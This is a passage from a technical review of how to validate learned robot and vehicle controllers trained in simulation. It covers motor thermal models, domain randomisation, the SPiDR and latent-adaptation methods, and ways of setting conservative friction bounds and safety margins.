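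To find out how much the electrical measurements contributed, the team also fitted all 22 parameters to temperature alone. That fit estimated idle power at 18 W, against the measured 44 W, and made the conductance from torso to air 72% lower. These errors partly cancel, because a torso that receives too little heat and also loses too little can still reach about the right temperature. But k came out 24% too high, so a single common factor can't explain the discrepancies. The temperatures evidently left other combinations of parameters poorly determined too, and the temperature-only model did worse on new runs.

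Ségas and colleagues fitted the final model to data from two runs of more than four hours each, on one robot running the manufacturer's controller. They planned the runs so that different parts would reveal different parameters. One run included standing with the legs splayed, which mainly heats the hip motors. The other included walking with a 5 kg payload shifted off centre, so that the legs carried unequal loads. Both ended with 90 minutes of rest, which showed how the robot cools.

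They then compared the model, which was fitted to a single robot, with 21 further runs on two robots. These runs covered three families of controller, payloads of up to 10 kg and speeds of up to 1.4 m/s. The root-mean-square error averaged less than 1 °C. In the worst run it was 1.25 °C across the twelve motors, and for the hottest motor alone it never exceeded 1.65 °C.

The team had also used nine of the 21 runs to choose among 1,129 versions of the network, so only the other twelve are a fully independent test. The average error on those twelve was 0.97 °C, so the selection can't have made the model look much more accurate than it is. A more important limitation for release is that the model received the torques, joint speeds and air temperature that the robot had recorded in each run. The comparison therefore shows that the model converts known loads into temperatures accurately, but not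 that a simulator predicts the loads accurately.

### Rewarding the final temperature

Penalising hot motors in simulation barely helps to train a cooler gait, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm has to link actions to their consequences within an episode. Episodes last seconds, while motors take tens of minutes to heat up. If sustained, an extra 10 W in one motor would raise its final temperature by about 20 °C, but over 20 seconds it delivers only 200 J. With a heat capacity of 421 J/K, the motor warms by about half a degree in that time, so a gait that will eventually overheat it scores almost the same as one that won't.

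Penalising the rate of warming has a different problem, because the score then depends partly on the motor's temperature at the start of the episode. The same gait heats a cold motor faster than a hot one.

Ségas and colleagues instead penalise the final temperatures that the current gait would produce if it continued. At every step, the program averages squared torque and joint speed over roughly the last second. It then solves 13 linear equations, each setting the heat one node gains equal to the heat it loses, to find the final temperature of every motor in air at 30 °C. These temperatures change within a single stride when the gait changes. As with the single motor, the equations do not contain heat capacities.

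Each of the twelve motor temperatures becomes a score s, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C. The program combines the scores as follows:

penalty = ( (s₁²⁰ + s₂²⁰ + … + s₁₂²⁰) / 12 )^(1/20)

The large exponent makes the result depend mostly on the hottest motor. If one gait would bring all twelve motors to 60 °C, every score is 0.5 and so is the penalty. If another would bring one motor to 80 °C and leave the rest at 40 °C, the penalty is 0.88. With an ordinary average, the second gait's penalty would be only 0.08, so training would favor it, even though the Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Using only the maximum would also avoid this mistake, but training would then receive no signal about the second-hottest motor.

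The finished controller has no temperature input. It learned to walk on straighter legs, which lowers the torque in the calves, whereas the ordinary learned controller crouched.

### Nineteen minutes and 174 minutes

On the real robot, carrying a 5 kg payload at 1 m/s on a flat indoor floor, the ordinary learned controller reached thermal shutdown after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The thermally trained controller walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. It drew 142 W on average, compared with 244 W for the ordinary controller. The room was at 22 °C for the ordinary controller's walk and 26 °C for the other, so the cooler air favoured the ordinary controller.

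These figures come from one run of each controller. A ninefold difference in walking time is unlikely to be due to chance, and the new controller also lasted longer in a second pair of runs, on a factory circuit with stairs and a ramp but no payload. The robot overheated after 111 minutes with the ordinary controller. With the new one, it walked for 193 minutes until its battery ran out, and it was still 22 °C below its temperature limit. But a single loaded run can't show how much the 14 °C would vary from one walk to the next.

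The size of the improvement also depends on which controller is the baseline. Ségas and colleagues trained a third controller with a simple penalty on squared torque, set as high as possible while still letting the robot learn to walk on all terrains. In simulation, with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C, the hottest motor's predicted final temperature was 131 °C for the ordinary controller, 80 °C for the torque-penalty controller and 72 °C for the thermally trained one. The torque penalty therefore seems to provide most of the cooling without a thermal network, although the remaining 8 °C is more than half the headroom found on the robot. The endurance walks did not include the torque-penalty controller.

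### What 14 °C of headroom allows

Suppose the developer wants to send this robot on a summer patrol with 5 kg on its back. The hottest motor reached about 72 °C in a 26 °C room, 46 °C above the air temperature. After 174 minutes, it must have been close to its final temperature. In a linear model, each extra degree of air temperature adds one degree to the motor, so it would reach 86 °C in 40 °C air, leaving no headroom.

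The true limit is probably slightly lower, because copper's resistance rises as it warms, so the same torque produces more heat. In a one-node version of the calculation, with all the heat coming from the winding, the motor reaches 86 °C in air at about 38 °C. Some of the real robot's heat comes from friction and electronics, which the rising resistance doesn't affect, so its limit should lie between 38 °C and the earlier estimate, assuming everything else stays as it was in the room.

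Simulation alone would have underestimated motor heating under load. Ségas and colleagues entered the torques and joint speeds recorded in the loaded run into the thermal model and obtained a final temperature 4.6 °C higher than the simulated average. Without a payload, the difference was only 0.8 °C. In a 30 °C room, the simulated gait with 5 kg reaches 72 °C, which is 14 °C below the 86 °C limit, but the recorded gait leaves only about 9 °C. The temperature measured in the actual run is consistent with this: 72 °C in a 26 °C room corresponds to about 76 °C in a 30 °C room, which leaves about 10 °C. The error therefore seems to come mainly from the simulated loads, not the thermal model. A reviewer who had only the simulation would set the maximum room temperature at 44 °C instead of 40 °C.

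The yard also has sun and wind, which the indoor tests excluded. Full sunlight delivers roughly 1,000 W per square metre, so a dark motor housing with 70 cm² facing the sun could absorb up to 7 W. At the study's figure of about 20 °C for 10 W, that would use up the 14 °C margin even on a 26 °C day. This is a rough upper estimate, because the housing would reflect some of the light and the legs would move in and out of shadow. Even so, the motors can get much hotter in the sun than in shade at the same air temperature.

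Wind usually helps cool the motors, but a tailwind can reduce cooling. In the Go2 network, the direct cooling of the front legs' motors is proportional to 1 + 0.5·v^0.68, where v is the walking speed. At 1 m/s in still air, this factor is 1.5. With a 1 m/s tailwind, the air would move along with the robot and the factor would drop to about 1, so these motors would lose a third of their direct cooling. The model can't represent this because it uses walking speed as its measure of airflow, which worked indoors.

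Neither pair of endurance walks combined a payload with stairs, though a patrol might require both. The thermal model could estimate motor heating in that case, but only from torques recorded or simulated for a loaded climb.

A direct trial is more practical for heat than for friction. Someone can load the robot, walk beside it in the yard on a hot afternoon and watch the motor temperatures level off over two hours or so, with plenty of time to stop the trial. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose hip motors overheated during long drives under the manufacturer's controller. The team suspected that the legs were slowly spreading outwards, and trained a gait that periodically lifts the feet. The robot then covered about 2.8 km of pavements, park and stairs without having to stop because of overheating.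 This is good evidence for that route in that day's weather, but without the air temperature and how close the motors came to their limits, a reviewer couldn't use it to predict what would happen on a hotter day.

### Controllers that read the motor temperature

The Go2 controller uses the same gait on a cold morning and a hot afternoon because it has no information about temperature. Two other 2026 methods give the controller measured motor temperatures so that it can change its gait as the motors warm up. Both teams used the Unitree A1, another commercial four-legged robot, with a 3 kg payload.

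In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) adopted the temperature reward that Müller and colleagues had designed for the snowman's neck. The controller loses reward whenever a motor warms faster than a maximum rate, which falls to zero as the motor approaches its temperature limit (60 °C here). Motor temperatures hardly change within a 20-second training episode, so the team started many episodes with the motors already near or above 60 °C. Air temperatures in training ranged from 0 to 35 °C.

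On flat ground at 1 m/s, a knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes with the ordinary controller. With the new controller, the robot walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The tests took place outdoors, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they could not start both walks at the same temperature. They also report that the new controller makes the robot walk cautiously even when its motors are cold, which hinders it on stairs and steep slopes.

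Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), from the same university, tried to remove that drawback in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. They first trained an ordinary walking controller and froze it, then trained a second network to add corrections to its commands. The second network's reward favours small corrections while the motors are cool and heavily penalises further warming once they pass about 50 °C.

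In simulated climbs that began with the motors at 30 °C, the combined controller performed almost as well as the ordinary one. When the motors began at 58 °C, it reduced the share of climbs with overheating from about 70% to below 10%, but the robot drifted off its planned path in about 70% of the climbs on stairs and 45% of those on slopes. Wan and colleagues explain that the controller changes heading to slow the rise in temperature, which they regard as a sign that the method adapts. Accepting this drift to reduce overheating may be reasonable on an open slope, but a reviewer would want to know whether the stairs are wide enough for it.

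The outdoor test covered 650 m of slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The ordinary controller overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway through the course. The combined controller finished in about 13 minutes with its motors below 50 °C. That is a good endurance result, but the hardware never reached the temperatures at which the simulated robot drifted.

| | Ségas and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
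|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and payload | Go2, 5 kg | A1, 3 kg | A1, 3 kg |
| Test ground | flat, indoors | flat, outdoors | mixed, outdoors |
| Ordinary controller overheated after | 19 min | about 7 min | about 5 min |
| Thermal controller walked for | 174 min (battery empty) | about 27 min (battery empty) | about 13 min (route finished) |
| Controller reads motor temperature | no | yes | yes |

The walking times do not rank the methods, because the robots, loads, routes and reasons for stopping all differ.

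Both A1 teams took their thermal parameters from *Temperature Distribution Prediction of the Quadruped Robot* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which fitted a whole-body network by least squares and reported a maximum error below 5 °C at the joints. An error in that model would affect the training of both controllers. On the robot, however, both respond to measured temperatures, so a motor that heats faster than predicted still triggers the cooler gait. The Go2 controller has no such correction, so an error in its thermal model would affect its gait unnoticed until a motor ran hot.

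The Go2 controller is easier to review because its gait doesn't depend on temperature. A test in a cool hall shows how it will walk on a hot day, and the thermal model can predict how hot its motors will get. A controller that changes its gait when hot also needs tests with hot motors, on the kinds of stairs and slopes where it will be used. For the A1, those tests have been done only in simulation.

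## Training in simulation when the true parameters are unknown

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) groups the ways to handle unknown parameters into aligning the simulator with the hardware before training, making the controller robust during training, and adapting it after deployment. The usual techniques are system identification, which fits the simulator to recordings from the machine; domain randomisation; and controllers that infer the parameter from recent motion. A project can combine these techniques, and each adds an assumption to the case for release.

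### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification searches for the parameter values that make the simulator reproduce what the hardware did, as in the Go2 thermal fit. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues applied the same idea with a neural network, which they trained on recordings from a robot's joints and used as the simulator's actuator model.

*Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) describes PACE, a method for legged robots that needs only joint-angle recordings:

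1. Hang the robot in the air with its body fixed and its legs free. Command all joints to swing back and forth at a steadily rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds, and record their angles.
2. Create 4,096 simulated copies of the hanging robot, each with different candidate parameters, and send them the same commands.
3. Score each copy by how far its joint angles depart from the recorded ones. Generate new candidates near the best ones and repeat until the score stops improving.
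4. Train the walking controller in a simulator with the winning values.

The score to minimise is the mean squared error over the K time steps of the recording:

error(p) = (1/K) · Σ ‖q_real − q_sim(p)‖²

Here q lists the joint angles and p lists the candidate parameters. Each joint has four parameters: an inertia, a damping coefficient (drag that grows with speed), a dry-friction torque and an angle-sensor offset. The delay between command and response adds one more, so a robot with twelve joints has 49 parameters, and the search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. Multiplying the gains of the joints' position controllers, the inertia and the damping by a common factor would leave the motion unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as in the motor temperature logs, so the team treats the gains as known and leaves them out of p.

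The team compared three controllers on ANYmal, a commercial four-legged robot that weighs 53 kg. The one trained without an actuator model lost control after about 3 seconds of walking forwards, and a crane caught the robot. The controllers trained with PACE and with the manufacturer's current actuator network both walked at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. PACE used about 20 seconds of joint-angle data, whereas the original 2019 network needed about 4 minutes of data with torque measurements. The PACE controller later covered 4.1 km of a running track on one battery charge. It used 32% less energy per metre, relative to weight, than an earlier ANYmal, but the robot version, training reward and weather also differed, so the saving can't all be attributed to PACE's fit.

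PACE also assumes that the joints behave in use as they did on the test stand. Bjelonic and colleagues list temperature and ageing among the causes of parameter changes, and the firmware settings must also match. Recordings of a robot hanging in the air contain no information about ground friction, and the team still randomized friction during training.

Fitting a simulator's parameters to data cannot add an effect that the simulator does not model. A controller trained to make the ANYmal robot run reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s on the ground, because the simulator did not include the real battery's 32 A current limit.

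How much engineers can learn about physical parameters from a recording also depends on the motion. Hard braking, for example, gives more information about a vehicle's tyres than gentle braking does. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Sim2Real Learning* describes a method that chooses a robot's commands to make the resulting data as informative as possible about the robot's parameters.

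### Training across a range

Domain randomisation does without a single best value. Peng and colleagues showed in 2018 that a robot arm could push an object to a target using a controller trained only in simulation, with randomly varied dynamics. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the parameters to vary and a range for each.
2. At the start of each simulated episode, draw a value for each parameter.
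3. Run the controller and record the reward.
4. Adjust the controller to raise the average reward over all draws, and repeat.

The average in the last step is a choice. Write J(π, θ) for the reward that controller π earns when the parameters are θ. A developer could maximise any of these:

- best guess: J(π, θ̂), where θ̂ is the estimate from the data
- average: the mean of J(π, θ) over the range
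- worst case: the lowest J(π, θ) anywhere in the range

In *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, Matni, Pappas and Recht compare three ways to train a controller for linear systems with quadratic costs. They take the range of possible parameters from data, as a confidence region around the estimate. In their account, training on the best guess performs well when it works but is unreliable with little data, training for the worst case is reliable but too cautious, and training for the average is both reliable and high-performing. This ranking may not hold in the cases where friction matters most, because a tyre that suddenly loses grip is far from linear.

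The cost of a wide range is easy to see in the braking example. Suppose a vehicle approaches a blind bend with 30 m of road in view and a reaction time of 0.5 s, and the controller cannot tell how slippery the road is. If it must be able to stop for every friction value in its range, the lowest value sets its speed everywhere:

| Lowest µ in the range | Highest speed that allows a stop in 30 m |
|---|---|
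| 0.8 | 18.1 m/s |
| 0.5 | 14.9 m/s |
| 0.3 | 11.9 m/s |
| 0.2 | 9.9 m/s |
| 0.1 | 7.2 m/s |

Including ice in the training range makes the vehicle drive 60% slower than necessary on a dry road. A developer under pressure to improve the average trip time therefore has a reason to raise the low end of the friction range, and nothing in the simulator prevents this.

### Ranges from habit and ranges from measurements

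Domain randomisation assumes that the real value of a parameter lies inside the range used in training. Whether this is true depends on where the range came from. In the PACE experiments, the team expected one hip joint of a robot named Tytan to have an inertia of about 0.025 kg·m², based on the motor's rotor and firmware, but the fitted value was 0.106 kg·m², about four times as much.

If a developer habitually varies every parameter by 20% either way, the inertia range for that joint would run from 0.020 to 0.030, and every simulated robot would have less than a third of the fitted value. A developer who had run the fit could centre the range on 0.106 instead. PACE came within 15% of the calculated inertia in bench tests of a single motor carrying known weights, with the firmware's compensation switched off, so a range from 0.09 to 0.12 would be a defensible start. That range is proportionally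 narrower than the habitual one but includes the fitted value.

The fitted inertia applies to only one simulator, though. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the surplus partly to design files that understate the leg's inertia, especially the thigh's. If someone later corrects the thigh's inertia in those files, 0.106 will be too high and the range will have to shift.

For the delivery route discussed earlier, a lower limit of 0.3 for the friction range could come from a previous project or from the proposed braking tests. A reviewer would know where and when that value held only if it came from the tests.

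Widening the range doesn't help if the developer varies the wrong parameter. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simulated race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The team widened the training range for the car's throttle parameter in steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. In a more detailed simulator, the car exceeded its safety limit at every width. The detailed simulator included tyre forces, but the training simulator ignored the interaction between tyre and ground, so varying the throttle presumably changed the car's speed without ever making it slide.

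### What an average can hide

In the blind bend example, if µ is drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0 and the developer accepts a controller that fails to stop in at most 5% of draws, a controller that drives at 10.7 m/s passes. It fails only when µ is below about 0.24, which happens in just under 5% of draws.

The controller fails every time on a road where the friction coefficient µ is 0.22. The simulator draws a new friction value for each episode, but a real road on a given morning has one value, which is the same for every vehicle in the fleet. An average failure rate of 5% across draws may therefore mean either rare failures on every road or certain failure on a few.

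The average also depends on how many easy cases the range includes. If the range had stopped at 0.6, the same controller would have failed in about 9% of draws. Adding dry roads nearly halves that figure without changing how the vehicle behaves on slippery ones. Training for the worst case avoids both problems, and here it would reduce speed by less than 1 m/s. At the least, a reviewer can ask for results at separate friction values instead of one figure for the whole range.

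### Turning disagreement into a safety penalty

The SPiDR method builds on constrained training, in which a controller earns reward but must keep its expected total cost from unsafe events below a budget d. Ordinary domain randomisation applies this budget to the average cost over the parameter range. SPiDR also uses the average, but makes it pessimistic.

An example from As and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how this can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. Suppose an action leads to a rewarding but costly state 51% of the time in simulation and 52% of the time in reality, and the budget allows exactly 51%. Training selects the action because it earns the most reward within the budget in simulation, but the real machine exceeds the budget.

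The overrun there is tiny, but small errors can add up over many steps. The team proves that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [ L · γ/(1−γ) · D ]

D is the distance between the next state a simulator predicts and the one the real machine would reach after the same action (strictly, a distance between two probability distributions). L measures how steeply the expected future cost changes with the machine's state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later events less weight. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, so even a small one-step error can have a large effect.

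Nobody can calculate D without data from the real machine. SPiDR replaces it with something a simulator can calculate:

1. Draw a simulator from the range and run the controller in it.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to n further simulators with different parameter draws, and let each predict the next state.
3. Calculate the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, and add these up. The sum, v, is the disagreement.
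4. Replace the safety cost c with c + λ·v, where λ sets the degree of pessimism.
5. Train the controller to earn as much reward as possible while the average of this penalised cost stays within d.

In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

Four simulators of the braking vehicle, with µ set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each start at 10 m/s. If the vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², all four predict a speed of 9.8 m/s after 0.1 s, so the penalty is zero. If it brakes as hard as it can, the predictions range from 9.12 to 9.71 m/s, with a variance of about 0.05. The controller can lower its penalised cost by approaching the bend slowly enough that it never needs full braking.

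But v measures how much the simulators differ from one another and does not directly measure how far they are from the real road. If the range ran only from 0.7 to 0.9, the variance would be about nine times smaller. On an icy road, all four simulators would then nearly agree but be badly wrong.

### What the theorem promises, and on what condition

The main theorem assumes an ideal penalty that uses the true error D of the worst simulator in the range. Any controller that stays within budget under that penalty also stays within budget on the real machine. The guarantee covers the expected total cost, so it allows some unsafe events whenever the budget is above zero and does not rule out a single severe one.

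A second theorem connects the ideal penalty to v. With high probability, the worst error is at most

C₁·v + C₂·ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The quantity ε limits how far the real machine's behaviour may depart from the blend of all the simulators in the range, and also how far any one simulator may depart from that blend. This is the assumption that ties the simulated range to the hardware. As and colleagues call it a mild gap, and point out that developers design their ranges with knowledge of the real system. That is fair for a robot on a laboratory floor. For a winter road nobody has measured, the assumption is the unvalidated premise in mathematical form. Adding simulators does not reduce ε.

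The theorems don't give a usable value of λ either. In simulation, As and colleagues first find the order of magnitude of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the safety cost. They then start on the real machine with the largest candidate and lower λ until the measured cost comes close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that the later trials only recover performance. This order of testing is sensible, but deciding whether the initial λ is large enough still depends on somebody's judgement of the simulator.

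### SPiDR on a robot and a race car

The hardware trials used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and a remote-controlled race car. On the robot, the cost was 1 for every step in which a joint came too close to the limit of its range, because extreme movements can make the legs collide. On the car, the cost of hitting an obstacle rose with speed, and leaving the arena also added to the cost. Each robot controller had ten trials, and each car controller had five.

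SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines, while ordinary domain randomisation far exceeded it despite meeting it in simulation. SPiDR's pessimism reduced performance little. The Go1 completed every trial without falling, and its reward dropped by about as much between simulation and hardware as it did with ordinary randomisation. The car performed better with SPiDR because the controller trained with ordinary randomisation often overshot the target. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm gave the same pattern. Another method, RAMU, completed only about 12% of the Go1 trials, but the comparison is uneven because RAMU had trained in a single simulator with no randomisation.

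The team also tried a simpler alternative, training ordinary randomisation with a smaller budget. On the race car this lowered the real cost, but not enough, even with a training budget of zero. The learning algorithm failed to meet that budget. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, whereas v is large only where the parameters matter.

These trials are good evidence that a controller can meet a safety limit in simulation and then break it on hardware, and that penalising disagreement can fix this. They are weaker evidence for releasing a controller without hardware tests, because the team tuned λ on the same two machines. They also provide little evidence about how large λ would have to be on a wet floor.

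### Controllers that infer the parameter

A controller that could tell ice from dry tarmac could choose a different speed for each instead of driving at 7.2 m/s on both. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this kind of adaptation in a four-legged robot. Using their method, rapid motor adaptation, the robot estimated the effects of properties such as friction and payload from its recent movements and adjusted its gait within a fraction of a second.

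Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, attach a safety bound to such a controller. Their method has these steps:

1. Create many simulated environments with different parameters.
2. In each, let an encoder network read a set of recorded transitions. Each transition contains a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward and the safety cost. The encoder outputs z, a short list of numbers that summarises the environment, together with an uncertainty.
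3. Train a controller that receives both the state and z to maximise reward while its expected cost stays within d.
4. After deployment, keep collecting transitions and updating z. The networks themselves no longer change.

The numbers in z only have to separate environments that call for different behaviour, and need not correspond to friction or mass. Han and Feng prove that if two environments call for different actions in the same state, a controller without z must be suboptimal in at least one environment, however much data it trains on.

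Their bound on the expected cost after deployment is

cost ≤ d + L_c · e(N)

where e(N) is the expected distance between the inferred z and the correct one after N real transitions, and L_c measures how quickly the cost changes with z. With invented values of d = 10 and L_c = 20, an error of 0.3 allows a cost of 16, and an error of 0.05 allows 11. SPiDR fixes its caution during training. Here the allowance for error shrinks as data arrive, but it is largest on the first day.

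Han and Feng compensate by making the controller cautious at first. For each action, it predicts a distribution of future costs and initially judges the action by the high-cost end of that distribution. As N grows, it considers more of the distribution and drives less defensively. The budget holds if this caution reduces the cost by at least L_c · e(N).

They tested the method on a navigation task and on a driving task in which an automated car follows a human-driven one. The "deployment" environments were new simulations, some of them deliberately outside the training conditions:

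| | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Navigation: reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Driving: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Inferred z | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

The adaptive controller met both limits and earned more reward than SPiDR. In the driving task, however, its cost was lower than SPiDR's by less than the reported spread of the results. SPiDR slightly exceeded the navigation limit here, but As and colleagues report that it met the limit in their version of the task, so the outcome evidently depends on the settings. Without the cautious start, the adaptive controller also exceeded the navigation limit until it had collected enough transitions.

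The bound needs more premises than SPiDR's first theorem. The real environment must fall within the training distribution, the controller must already be safe in simulation, and the developer must know e(N), L_c and the savings from caution, all of which Han and Feng calibrate in simulation. A further assumption is that e(N) goes to zero as data accumulate, which may not hold for friction. As with the road logs, gentle driving barely distinguishes a low friction peak from a high one, so z may never settle on the right value, however large N becomes, and the cautious start makes this worse.

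Han and Feng also assume that the environment stays fixed after deployment, and leave sudden changes, such as dry pavement turning to ice, to future work. A controller that had correctly inferred that the road was dry would take the blind bend at about 18 m/s. If the bend itself were icy (µ = 0.1), it would need about 174 m to stop. A controller that could not adapt, trained for the worst case on a range that included ice, would have arrived at 7.2 m/s and stopped within the 30 m it could see.

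## Choosing conservative values and margins

A controller that takes every blind bend at 7.2 m/s can stop on ice because its training range included a friction coefficient of µ = 0.1. If nobody has measured the road's friction, the developer has to decide where that range ends. Developers usually aim for a conservative value, an assumption chosen so that any error is more likely to overstate danger than understate it. The margin is the distance between the predicted operating point and the limit at which harm or shutdown begins.

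### Four ways to set a bound

This example uses the bend with 30 m of road in view and a reaction time of 0.5 s. The developer has made 59 braking tests along the route on wet days. The peak friction coefficients from these tests have a mean of 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a lowest value of 0.27 (all invented numbers).

**Physical worst case.** This ignores the tests and takes the lowest value that any condition c in the operational design domain could produce:

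µ_bound = min µ(c)

Setting a worst-case bound requires physics and a complete list of conditions. The friction coefficient µ can be as low as 0.05 on ice, so if ice is possible, the lower bound is 0.05. But some quantities have no clear physical limit. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that µ can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof that needs an upper limit on friction must also restrict which tyres a car may have.

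**Quantile of measured data.** This is the value that only a chosen share p of cases falls below. A sample gives only an estimate of it, so the developer also has to allow for sampling error. Statisticians call the result a tolerance bound. In its simplest form, the developer takes the lowest of n independent measurements, which is at or below the true quantile with confidence

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5% and n = 59 this is 95%, so the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of cases have friction below 0.27. Lowering that limit to 1% of cases at the same confidence takes 299 tests, and lowering it to one case in a million takes about three million. Newcomer, in *A New Approach to Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, proposes using tolerance intervals to set margins and requires a well-understood dataset. Here that means independent tests sampled from the conditions of use, so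 59 stops on a single wet day would support a claim only about that day.

**Factor of safety.** The developer divides the best estimate by a fixed number F:

µ_bound = µ_estimate / F

With F = 1.5, the bound is 0.30. The evidence for a factor is a long record of similar machines for which it was large enough, but learned controllers have little such record.

**Probability constraint.** This limits the chance of a bad outcome, for example P(stopping distance > 30 m) ≤ ε. If friction is constant over the braking distance and normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the condition becomes

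v·t + v² / (2g·(m − z·σ)) ≤ 30 m

where z is 2.33 for a risk of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. The evidence needed is the whole distribution, including its tail.

| Method | Friction bound | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical worst case, ice possible | 0.05 | 5.2 m/s |
| Lowest of 59 tests | 0.27 | 11.4 m/s |
| Factor of safety of 1.5 | 0.30 | 11.9 m/s |
| Probability constraint, 1% | 0.26 | 11.2 m/s |
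| Probability constraint, one in a million | 0.07 | 6.1 m/s |

Three of the methods give similar speeds, 11 to 12 m/s, but they all use the same 59 wet-weather tests, so all three would be wrong on ice. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the normal curve being right far beyond what 59 tests could show, so it may be less cautious than it looks.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

The US nuclear weapons laboratories also have to vouch for machines on limited test data. They use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reviews. In its simplest form:

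M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

confidence ratio = M / U

V is the best estimate of a performance figure at the low end of its operating range, and T is the best estimate of the threshold it has to exceed. U₁ is how much lower than V the true performance might be, and U₂ is how much higher than T the true threshold might be. If the ratio is above 1, the lowest credible performance exceeds the highest credible threshold.

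In the earlier test, a vehicle at 10 m/s had to stop within 30 m, which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.20 if its reaction time is 0.5 s. If the reaction time could be 0.7 s, the threshold could be 0.22, so U₂ is 0.02. With an estimated friction of 0.45, give or take 0.15, M is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, U is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17, and the ratio M/U is about 1.5.

The National Academies committee calls QMU sound and valuable but has serious criticisms. The laboratories had no agreed definition of U and no settled way to combine uncertainties from many sources. Some quantities have distributions with long tails, so no finite U covers every case. The values of U₁ and U₂ also rest on approximations, and the laboratories used expert judgement to fill these gaps.

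The missing definition matters a great deal in the braking example. If the 0.15 is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, friction falls below the 0.20 threshold about 5% of the time. If it is two standard deviations, that happens about once in 2,000 cases, yet the ratio is still 1.5. The committee concludes that one or a few such ratios cannot convey everything a proper assessment needs, and that the ratio works best for tracking a change over time. A fleet operator could use it to track tyre wear.

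### When low friction is the dangerous assumption

So far, a lower friction value has always been the more cautious one. That stops being true when the vehicle follows another car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017, includes this minimum following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car is assumed to accelerate at a during the reaction time ρ, then brake at b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f from the start. If the calculated distance is negative, the required distance is zero. On a flat road with good brakes, each car's braking limit is its own µ times g. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, defines a distance as safe only with respect to the braking assumed for both cars.

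If both cars are driving at 15 m/s and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s reaction time, it covers 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s before it starts braking.

| Follower's µ | Lead car's µ | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | about 10 m |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | about 13 m |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | about 37 m |

Lowering the friction for both cars adds only 3 m, because the formula subtracts the lead car's braking distance, which also grows. If only the follower is on a slippery surface, the lead car stops in 14 m and the follower needs 43 m after its reaction time. A developer who assumes µ = 0.3 for both cars would keep a gap of 13 m. With that gap, a follower that is alone on the slippery surface would hit the lead car at about 12 m/s, just as the lead car came to rest.

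Two cars on the same road can have different friction. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes on a cleared tyre track in snow while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. Winter tyres on one car and summer tyres on the other would have a similar effect. For the lead car, therefore, the dangerous error is to underestimate friction. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) also note this in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*. The conservative choice is to assume low friction for the follower and high friction for the lead car.

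How hard to assume the vehicle ahead can brake is partly a question for standards. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, covers what an automated vehicle should assume about other road users. An IEEE overview (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For car-following, the standard requires an upper bound on the lead vehicle's braking, but the overview gives only a symbol for it, not a number. A companion guide, IEEE (2024), covers how to choose and validate the values. The overview also cites a German regulation that lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example, this limit raises the distance for a follower on µ = 0.3 from 37 m to 40 m. The standard leaves out perception and prediction errors, according to IEEE's working group, so a wrong friction estimate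 is outside its scope.

Assuming low friction creates a similar problem for a gripper, which must then squeeze harder. This prevents drops but may crush the object.

### A speed planner with a lower bound on friction

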